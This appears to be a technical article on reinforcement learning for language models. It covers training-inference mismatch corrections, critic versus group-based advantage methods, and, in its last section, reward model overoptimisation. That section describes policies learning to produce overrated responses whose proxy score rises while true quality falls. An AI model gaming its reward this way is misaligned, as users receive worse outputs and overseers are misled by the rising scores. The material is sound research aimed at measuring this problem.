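In principle, importance sampling corrects for both gaps. It weights each response by the whole response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the generation software, which makes the average update correct. But small differences in token probabilities compound in this ratio over a long response.

The table assumes that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 2%. The last column is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is a response's weight.

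| Tokens per response | Median weight | 1,000 weighted responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 961 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 670 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 18 |

When responses are 10,000 tokens long, most contribute very little to the update, and a few with huge importance weights determine it. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with stale responses in GRPO and REINFORCE.

Most methods therefore use a separate ratio for each token, as PPO does. Zheng and colleagues show that this token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the true objective. The gradients of the two objectives are equal when the current policy and the generating policy are identical, and they diverge as the policies do. So the approximation is accurate only when both gaps are small.

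The tests used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with 8-bit generation and 16-bit training to make the mismatch large. With one update per batch, plain REINFORCE with token weights and a group baseline was the most stable version and scored best. Without the token weights, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Staleness can't explain the collapse, because every sample came from the current model. Dividing the loss by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores.

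### Truncating, masking and replaying

A single token's ratio can still be extreme, especially if the token is rare. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2025 to address engine mismatch, and libraries including verl and OpenRLHF adopted it. IcePop instead drops any token whose ratio between the two engines falls outside a set range. The table uses example values of 2 for the cap and 0.5 to 2 for IcePop's range.

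| Token's ratio | Full weight | Truncated weight | IcePop's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

IcePop makes sense if an extreme ratio is more likely to be a numerical error than a real change in the policy. Unlike PPO's clip, it drops the token whether the update would raise or lower the token's probability. Developers can also mask whole responses. According to *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?*, DeepSeek V3.2 keeps every response with a non-negative advantage but drops those with a negative advantage if their average log-ratio is too large. *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) lists clipped importance sampling and a correction for engine mismatch among the methods that stabilised training of a trillion-parameter model.

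Routing replay, which the Qwen team needed for GRPO, makes the ratios themselves less extreme in mixture-of-experts models. One version, R2, reuses the experts that the training software chose under the old weights. The other, R3, reuses the experts that the generation software chose, so it reduces both the gap between old and current weights and the gap between the generation and training software. Both versions can force the model to train with different routing from what it will use later. R2 avoids this in the first update on a batch, because the old weights are still the current ones.

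Zheng and colleagues tried both with several updates per batch.

| Updates per batch | Better version |
|---|---|
| 1 | neither; R3 brought no gain, and R2 doesn't apply |
| 2 | R2 |
| 4 or 8 | R3 |

With two or four updates, training collapsed early if either routing replay or the clip was left out. The clip compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, both computed by the training software, so only staleness affects it. The token weight uses the full ratio and is capped at 5.

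The runs without a clip used a method similar to CISPO, which Khatri and colleagues had found robust. The results may differ because the Qwen tests used 8-bit generation, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

None of these corrections is certain to keep working through a long run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that importance sampling can eventually fail because the mismatch changes during training. In a run of Qwen3-4B with one update per batch, they suppressed the mismatch near step 3,000 just by lowering the learning rate. Smaller updates shouldn't have had that effect if the mismatch were only fixed rounding noise.

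### What the clip does with old samples

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* questions whether a group-based method needs fresh samples in the first place. Its derivation starts from the KL-regularised objective, with the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\tau$ as the penalty's coefficient. At the optimum, any two responses to a prompt satisfy

$$r_1 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} = r_2 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

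A natural loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs in a group. Before the first step, $\pi = \pi_t$ and both logarithms are zero, so the gradient depends only on the differences between rewards. Summing over the pairs gives a step proportional to $\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$, which is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline. The derivation does not assume that the responses came from $\pi_t$.

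Training on old data can still lead the policy to settle on a worse answer. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and an old policy sampled them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for an average reward of 0.58. With a step size of 1, the average update changes each answer's raw score by its old probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The changes are $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$, $0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132$ and $0.3 \times (-0.58) = -0.174$. If training continues on the same data, every update repeats these changes. The second answer's score rises faster than the first's, and the policy ends up always choosing the second answer, which is worth only 0.8. Fresh samples would prevent this, because the average reward would approach 0.8 as the policy favored the second answer, and that answer's advantage would disappear.

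So the method needs either a limit on how far it updates the model on one set of data or a better choice of data. On this view, the clip is useful as a limit, and the importance weights matter much less. The paper's experiments support this, and show that developers can often speed up learning without making it unstable by widening the clipping range far beyond the usual values. DeepSeek's $\epsilon = 10$ for R1 fits that finding.

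The Qwen result, where removing the importance weights wrecked training, seems to contradict it, but the two papers probably concern different gaps. Clipping can limit staleness, which comes from the updates, but not an engine mismatch that exists before any update.

### Score centering

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains why even a small mismatch between the policy that generated the samples and the current policy can ruin a training run. It starts with an environment that gives every response a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero if the samples come from the current policy, but not if they come from a slightly different one.

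Suppose a single weight controls the choice between tokens A and B, as in the earlier REINFORCE example. The training software gives A a probability of 0.5, but the generation software gives it 0.6. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the average update is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which makes A more likely. The training software then copies its weights to the generation software, which again gives A too high a probability. If this error always multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, then after 20 average updates with a step size of 1, the training software gives A a probability of 0.82, even though A never earned a higher reward than B.

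Marek and Ryabinin call this *drift*. Let $s$ be the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability (statisticians call it the score, which has nothing to do with the reward). Let $\bar s$ be the average of $s$ over tokens drawn by the generation software. After any given text, the expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\, s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R]\; \bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}(R, s)}_{\text{learning signal}}$$

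Drift pulls the trained policy toward the generating one. Supervised training on another model's outputs has the same effect but is stable because that model stays fixed. Here the target is a distorted copy of the policy and changes whenever the policy does, so the error accumulates. Subtracting a group average reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive for a half-written solution that is going well and negative for one that already contains a mistake.

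The correction replaces $s$ with $s - \bar s$, which makes the drift term exactly zero. Full importance sampling also removes the drift, but its weights are noisy, and capping them brings some of the drift back. A perfect critic would remove the drift too, because the expected advantage would then be zero after every partial response.

Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the generation software's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Storing them for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the training software's probabilities. In their tests, this worked as well as the exact version, even when they stored only 32 tokens per position.

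The first experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, with random noise added to the weights used for generation. With the most noise, training was stable only with score centering, either alone or combined with truncation or masking. The second experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained on mathematics, with progressively lower numerical precision in the generation software. The figures are accuracy on the training problems.

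| Generation software | No correction | Masked weights | Truncated weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | similar | similar | similar |
| Also a 4-bit cache of earlier tokens | collapsed within 200 steps | collapsed late | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | under 5% | under 5% | 12% | 30% |

The advantage is large only in the last row, a deliberately severe setting. Marek and Ryabinin treat short runs with a severe mismatch as a stand-in for long runs with a mild one, since drift takes time to accumulate. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it in a long run.

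Score centering alone is less effective against staleness. When the generation software received new model weights only every 64 steps, combining score centering with truncated or masked importance weights gave the best results. PPO and DAPO did not collapse in this test but did with 8-bit integers, which again suggests that clipping handles staleness but not mismatch.

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, tested the method independently and confirmed that it produces much less extreme gradients than full importance sampling. But they also found that it can fail when the policy moves far from the one that generated the data. Even with drift removed, the old policy still finished each response. An agent that learns to open a different file will face different choices afterwards, and the old runs may contain little information about them. Bai and colleagues therefore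 add a KL penalty for moving away from the generating policy. With truncated weights, this version had the best results on all six agent tasks, and its score on AppWorld was 14.3% higher than with score centering alone. Lambert lists the StableReinforce method in Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker and the model Ripple-65B as industrial uses of score centering.

### Removing the mismatch at its source

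The alternative is to make both programs compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities. In *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe REINFORCE Zero, which does this and then corrects for staleness with ordinary token weights, without a cap or a mask. They argue that the weights can handle staleness because it changes the ratios smoothly, while engine mismatch fluctuates and persists despite the weights. REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates. It also learned with a lag of 64 updates on tool-use agent tasks, and with lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics.

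Asynchronous training ran steps at 2.40 times the rate of synchronous training. Both used the matching code, so the figure measures the speedup from asynchrony and excludes the slowdown from exact agreement.

Google's version, for its TPU processors, keeps generation and training as separate programs. It fixes the order of additions within and between chips, uses the same final calculation for token probabilities in both programs, and reuses the generation code inside the trainer. Google checked it on 64 chips. It addresses synchronous training, where making the two programs agree exactly removes the only gap between them. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses the related problem of keeping results identical when generation and training divide the model among processors differently.

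*No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used generation program, described an earlier method for exact agreement that made training much slower.

| Method | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Score centering, 0.6B and 30B models | within 1% of the other methods' running time | Marek and Ryabinin |
| Exact agreement, Qwen3 1.7B | run 2.4 times slower | vLLM |
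| Exact agreement, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.7% lower generation throughput | Shen and colleagues |
| Exact agreement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | generation step within 10% of the fast version | Shen and colleagues |

Every figure in the table comes from the developers of the method it describes. NVIDIA and Inferact reported the stability results for REINFORCE Zero, and Google reported the TPU results. But Bai and colleagues have independently tested score centering, and they found a weakness. Score centering's 1% overhead figure applies only to Marek and Ryabinin's generation software, and they haven't measured the overhead in vLLM. Exact agreement also takes engineering work for each model and type of processor, and it doesn't address staleness.

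Exact agreement may not be necessary in every run. Marek and Ryabinin note that one team found 8-bit generation stable with token weights alone, while Microsoft AI saw runs diverge despite 16-bit generation and considerable effort to reduce the mismatch. They suggest that run length explains the difference, because a mild mismatch takes more steps to destabilize training.

### Signs of trouble

The most useful number to log is the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities for the same tokens and weights. vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026) describes an average absolute difference of about 0.028 as healthy for the model GLM-4.5-Air. A sharp rise in this gap often accompanies a collapse, so it is a better warning than any fixed threshold. Zheng and colleagues track the KL divergence between the two programs for this reason, along with entropy.

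A run's averages can look normal shortly before it fails. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a GLM-5.2 run by the company Fireworks in which the KL divergence was about 0.013, yet clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exact agreement clipped no tokens and stayed stable. The share of tokens that a cap or mask affects is therefore worth logging, along with the largest ratios and the effective sample size.

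Logging the two factors of the ratio separately also helps, though the training software must then recompute each token's probability under the old weights. If the first factor is far from 1, the problem is in the software. Google's engineers locate it by having the generation software rescore its finished responses in one pass. If the new probabilities differ from those recorded during generation, the generation software is inconsistent between generating and scoring. If they match but the training software's probabilities differ, the problem is a mismatch between the two programs.

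If the second factor grows with the age of the responses, the lag is too long or the updates are too large. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* recommends starting with a lag of about one step and raising it only if training has to wait for generation.

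## Choosing between a critic and a group

### Memory and computation

A critic is a second trained network, so it takes extra memory and computation, while a group-based method needs several responses to each prompt. With the Adam optimiser, a trained weight usually takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. A frozen weight takes 2 bytes. The table applies these figures to a policy with 7 billion parameters and other networks of the same size.

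| Network | PPO | Group-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Critic, trained | 112 GB | none |
| Reward model, frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reference model, frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | 252 GB | 140 GB |

The totals leave out the memory for generation and for activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. Even without these, PPO needs at least four 80 GB processors, and the group-based method needs at least two. With a verifier and no reference model, the totals are 224 GB for PPO and 112 GB for the group-based method, so the critic doubles the memory.

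A critic adds relatively little computation, because most of the computation goes into generating responses. In Wei and colleagues' runs with agents, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time. If training the policy takes the other 20%, and training a critic takes as much again, the total rises from 100 to 120 units. The critic then reduces total computation if it cuts the number of responses needed by more than a sixth.

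### How batch size changes the answer

Most comparisons of the two approaches use a single batch size (the number of responses per policy update). In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei and colleagues varied batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
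| Longest attempt | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Both methods used the same objective, which drops tokens whose probability ratio falls outside 0.5 to 5, so the main difference was in how they computed advantages. "PPO" in this study therefore refers to a method that computes advantages with a critic but doesn't use PPO's clip. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled up to 16. Wei and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the setting in length-adaptive GAE that determines how much the advantages rely on the critic's later predictions. They call $\alpha = 0.1$ heavy bootstrapping, and 0.5 and 1.5 light bootstrapping.

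#### Direction and noise

Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic biases the average update, and a larger batch can't correct that. A group average mainly adds noise, which a larger batch reduces. Wei and colleagues describe each method with two numbers. *Alignment*, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so 1 means the same direction. The *noise scale*, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about

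$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\right] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Noise determines the result when $B$ is much smaller than $\nu$. When $B$ is much larger, the cosine approaches $c$ and more responses barely help. The table uses invented values: $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$ for heavy bootstrapping, $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}500$ for light bootstrapping, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$ for the group.

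| Batch size | Critic, heavy bootstrapping | Critic, light bootstrapping | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which the group overtakes the critic:

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{critic}}^2\, \nu_{\text{group}} - c_{\text{group}}^2\, \nu_{\text{critic}}}{c_{\text{group}}^2 - c_{\text{critic}}^2}$$

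For heavy bootstrapping this is $(0.64 \times 4000 - 500)/0.36$, or about 5,700. For light bootstrapping it is about 21,600.

A critic should have the advantage on longer tasks. The gradient for an attempt is a sum with one term per action, but the attempt receives only one reward. Wei and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance can grow in proportion to the number of actions, so a group-based method may need a proportionally larger batch.

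They checked this account on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula's typical error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and 0.015 on Pendulum, where a pole must be swung up and balanced. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. The critic's results matched the account less closely. Its alignment on HalfCheetah was always lower than GRPO's, as expected, but its noise was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons.

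#### Where the group catches up

In the next table, "group from 256" means that GRPO led at a batch size of 256 and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means that the critic no longer led from 256 onward and that it and GRPO were level at the largest size. A lead counts only if it is more than twice the standard error of the difference.

| Task | Critic, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Critic, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Critic, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
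|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | group from 4 | group from 4 | group from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | group from 256 | group from 1,024 | group from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | group from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | group from 16 | group from 16 | group from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | group from 4,096 | tie from 16,384 | critic ahead throughout |
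| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | tie from 256 | critic still ahead | critic still ahead |
| Mathematics | group from 1,024 | tie from 1,024 | tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | not tested | tie from 2,048 | tie from 2,048 |

In three cells, the critic still led at the largest batch size tested. Lightly bootstrapped critics lost their lead completely only on the shorter control tasks. Bootstrapping added little there. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic-based method scored within 0.004 of the version with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size, so the critic was useful mainly as a baseline.

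The language-model scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks. The models started at 20.0 and 18.0.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | Critic, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Critic, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
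| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

#### What the critic saves

On the terminal benchmarks, the critic with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 responses per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 GPU-hours leave out about 50 for training the critic beforehand, which several runs shared. A single run would take about 141 GPU-hours in total, still less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched both critic versions and used 18–29% less computation.

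The saving at small budgets depends on the test, though. On 500 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, GRPO with 512 responses scored 61.5%, while the critic with 128 scored 56.1%. When both methods used the same number of responses, the critic was ahead on these tasks too at 128 and 512, but GRPO scored slightly higher at 2,048.

The terminal results also come from one training run per setting, so their error bars reflect variation between repeated evaluations of the same model, not between runs. Both critic versions beat GRPO at both of the smaller batch sizes, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Wei and colleagues used one starting model per task and the same policy learning rate at every batch size. Their critics for terminal agents could also see the grading tests and the target state. They measured the benefit of this extra information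 only in mathematics, where it was negligible.

As in Qi and colleagues' comparison, the critic-based method used more distinct prompts per update. Wei and colleagues found that this made little difference to the accuracy of a single update on HalfCheetah, where using 16 attempts per starting state instead of one changed the critic's expected cosine by at most 0.01. The variety of prompts or starting states could still matter over a whole run.

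According to Wei and colleagues, two earlier papers also found PPO stronger than GRPO on longer tasks. *Learning without critics?* (2025) studied classical control problems, and *Turn-PPO* (2026) studied agents that act over several turns. Wei and colleagues also cite *RAGEN* (2025), in which the ranking varied from task to task.

### Waiting for the slowest response

The critic has another benefit in asynchronous training. A group-based method can't compute any advantages until every response in the group is finished. If one response in ten is very slow, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one, and the other responses in those groups will grow stale in the meantime.

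Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sample one response per prompt and train on it as soon as it finishes. Their method, SAO, depends on a good critic, and they changed the critic's training in several ways:

- The critic trains on a large set of responses before reinforcement learning begins.
- It makes two updates for each policy update, so that it can keep up with the policy.
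- Its attention layers stay frozen, because their gradients were unstable. This also saves memory.
- Its advantages skip text that the policy didn't write, such as the output of a command.

To illustrate the last change, suppose the critic predicts 0.6 at the final token of a command. The command's output shows a failed test, and the critic predicts 0.3 when the policy starts its next action. SAO assigns the drop of 0.3 to the end of the command, without using the critic's predictions at the output's tokens. Hou and colleagues also tried giving every token in a turn the same advantage, but after 400 updates this scored 87.3% at best on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% for a separate advantage for each token.

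SAO also masks tokens much as IcePop does, but it applies the limits to the full ratio, which includes staleness as well as engine mismatch. For mathematics, it kept tokens with ratios between 0.7 and 6. The table separates the effect of this mask from that of the critic. All the models started from Qwen3-30B-A3B and could use Python on the mathematics problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
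|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% | not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 29.8% |

Most of SAO's lead over plain GRPO comes from the mask. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores are from before the collapse. With the same mask, GRPO trained stably and finished about 4 points behind SAO on mathematics and 2.8 points behind on software repair. The batch size was 128, and Wei and colleagues' critics also did well on long tasks at that size.

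Even that smaller lead depends on how the critic is trained. SAO fell to 69.8% on BeyondAIME with one critic update per policy update, and to 90.6% on AIME 2025 when all of the critic's weights were trained. Both scores are below masked GRPO's. Replacing the critic with an average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards lowered the AIME 2025 score to 79.8%, slightly below the model's score before reinforcement learning.

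A critic can also adjust when the reward changes. In a simulated writing service, Hou and colleagues switched the preferred style during training and allowed one response per prompt. SAO recovered faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still contained scores from the old preference.

### Starting with an untrained critic

Hou and colleagues' pretrained critic isn't public. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, reproduced SAO without one, using a critic that started as a copy of the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with and without Python. When the policy began to learn at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 without Python and −5 with it, far worse than a constant prediction. It didn't reach zero until about step 30 or 36.

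The proposed solution, Li2SAO, starts with groups of eight responses per prompt and uses GRPO's advantages to train the policy while the critic learns. The critic's target is the reward minus the group's average, so it can't reduce its loss just by recognising easy problems. The critic also learns to score correct responses above incorrect ones to the same prompt. Once it does this reliably, or after 150 steps at the latest, training switches to one response per prompt and uses the critic to compute the advantages. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

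| Method | No tools, step 100 | No tools, step 500 | Python, step 100 | Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| SAO without a pretrained critic | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

The untrained critic clearly hurt early progress, although it can't explain the whole deficit. Without tools, the gap in training accuracy opened after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive.

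Li2SAO's final lead is also hard to attribute to its critic. In training without tools, it switched from group advantages to the critic at step 142, but it was already 7.4 points ahead of GRPO at step 100, more than its final lead of 3.4 points. That early lead must come from something else, perhaps chance variation between runs or the way each method treats stale tokens.

The time savings are more convincing. Each run took 500 steps on eight processors, and the table gives the hours.

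| Method | Processors for training and generation | No tools | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| SAO without a pretrained critic | 4 and 4 | 31.8 | 35.5 |
| Li2SAO | 4 and 4 | 28.9 | 33.1 |

Both critic-based methods were faster than GRPO's better arrangement, even though they also had to train a second network. Wei and colleagues' GPU-hours exclude idle time, so they don't reflect this benefit. Part of the time saved without tools may come from response length, since GRPO's responses became the longest late in training. Staleness fell sharply when Li2SAO switched to single responses, which supports the explanation that groups were slowing training.

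On software repair, the differences were small. Bai, Wang and colleagues trained two 30-billion-parameter models, one general and one for coding, and tested them on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The general model solved 24.6% of the tasks when trained with GRPO, 25.8% with GSPO, 25.4% with SAO (without a pretrained critic) and 27.2% with Li2SAO. The coding model solved 52.8%, 53.6%, 53.2% and 54.2% respectively, a difference of three tasks between GSPO and Li2SAO.

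### What developers use

The clearest example of a return to critics is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. It has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them per token, according to the developer's model page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. When released, it ranked highest on Artificial Analysis's index among models with downloadable weights, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*.

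Earlier GLM models used GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team divided each attempt into pieces, which made attempts hard to average, so it switched to PPO with a critic. Averaging is still possible, because each attempt can have one final score. But every piece of an attempt then gets the same advantage, and an attempt with ten pieces contributes ten times as many training texts as an attempt with one, unless developers reweight them.

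Hou and Li developed SAO as interns at Z.ai, and Hou and colleagues report its use in GLM-5.2's agentic training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agentic tasks and general requests. If GLM-5.2 kept that sequence, the reasoning and general stages could still use groups. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the notable techniques across GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3.

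GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 62.0 for GLM-5.1, but this is weak evidence about the critic's effect because Z.ai also extended the context to a million tokens, changed the architecture and trained the model on longer tasks. Machine Heart's *Is GRPO Obsolete?* describes a vigorous debate among researchers about the switch. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that GRPO isn't obsolete, at least for short tasks and large batches.

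Several other developers of open models have described group-based methods. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, Alibaba's Qwen team developed GSPO for its mixture-of-experts models, and MiniMax trained M1 with CISPO, which also computes advantages from a group of responses. Those reports date from 2025, and the developers may have changed methods since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't disclosed whether they train their current leading models with a critic, so it isn't publicly known which approach is more common at the frontier.

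### A starting point for new runs

The table below draws on these experiments, which mostly used models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, so its batch sizes are rough guides. Asynchronous training with very uneven response lengths can shift the choice towards a critic, and tight memory or little time to tune a second network can shift it towards a group. When the choice is close, a short comparison should give both methods the same GPU-hours, including any critic pretraining.

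| Can the environment restart for repeated attempts? | Task length | Responses per update | Cost of a response | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | any | any | any | critic; for short general requests, a batch-average baseline may be enough |
| Yes | short, one turn | up to about 100 | any | critic with light bootstrapping |
| Yes | short, one turn | 1,000 or more | low | group |
| Yes | long, many turns | up to about 500 | high | pretrained critic with light bootstrapping |
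| Yes | long, many turns | 2,000 or more | low | group |
| Yes | long, many turns | 2,000 or more | high | critic with a smaller batch, compared with a group at equal cost |

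## Checking that a higher score means better behaviour

PPO and the group-based methods train a model to produce responses that score highly. Some of these responses are good, but others score higher than their quality warrants. If training goes on long enough, the model mostly produces overrated responses, and the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

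### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy. The gold model also scored the policy's responses during training, but those scores were not used to train the policy.

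The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold score followed one curve for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-N sampling:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty's coefficient.) The first curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gain there is $\beta d^*$. The second curve peaks at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Measured relative to its peak, each curve has the same shape whatever the constants are.

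| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain, reinforcement learning | Share of the best gain, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% | 75% |
| one half | 95% | 91% |
| at the peak | 100% | 100% |
| twice | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | below the starting point |

If the curves hold, stopping somewhat before the peak gives up very little of the possible improvement, but optimizing far past it can erase all of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt (a divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (a divergence of about 10).

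Larger proxy models led to higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy faster, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

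In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given divergence was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty only made the policy stop sooner. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests with a learned reward, the penalty clearly raised win rates, but the runs without it may have continued past their peak.

#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

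Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both have a normal distribution. Among responses with a proxy score $\hat x$, measured from the average, the expected true score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise $Z$ has a quarter of the true score's variance, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of true score, so the true score keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. The true score can fall only if the errors get worse where the proxy score is highest, for instance because the policy has started producing a kind of text that was missing from the reward model's training comparisons.

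The gold model also only stands in for human labellers. It is an ordinary reward model of the same family as the proxies, and it labelled each pair without the noise that human labellers add. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends this set-up by arguing that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating people, whose preferences it generally can't represent exactly. This makes it credible that human ratings would also rise and then fall, but the exact position of the peak won't carry over to them.

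#### What later work added

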